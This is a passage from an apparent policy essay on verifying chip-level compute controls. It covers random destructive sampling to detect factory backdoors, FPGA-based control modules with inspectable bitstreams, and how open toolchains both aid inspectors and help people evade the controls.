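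Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips, although the inspection would destroy every chip in it. A backdoor in the factory's masks would be in every chip, so examining one would be enough if the inspectors recognised the backdoor. If someone had altered only 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one altered chip.

Putting the control module in an FPGA would avoid some of this work, because inspectors could check its bitstream with ordinary software. The bunnie studios essay argues that even Project X-Ray's incomplete database is useful, since an inspector can notice an unfamiliar feature switching on without knowing what it does. The designer can also randomise the position of the logic, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip to alter. An FPGA module would be slower than a fixed circuit,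 which could be a serious problem if all of an accelerator's data had to pass through it. It would also need protection against physical attacks. *Design and Implementation of a Physically Secure Open-Source FPGA and Toolchain* (Meschkov, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open FPGA designed to resist such attacks.

But the people a control is meant to restrict can download the same tools. They can study the module for weaknesses, or build their own circuits on chips that have no module. Publishing the module's source code seems worth the risk, because a sound design relies on secret keys and tamper-resistant hardware rather than on hiding how it works. Unlocked chips are a bigger problem, since an open toolchain lets their owners work without the vendor.

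Governments could partly limit this drawback. Inspectors auditing a control module need its source code and a documented format for the one FPGA it runs on, which can be a small one, while someone building a restricted accelerator needs a documented format for a large FPGA. A government could therefore support open tools for the control module without publishing the format of every data-centre FPGA. The iCE40 and 7-series formats are already public and cannot be made secret again, so using those chips for an inspectable control would reveal very little new information.
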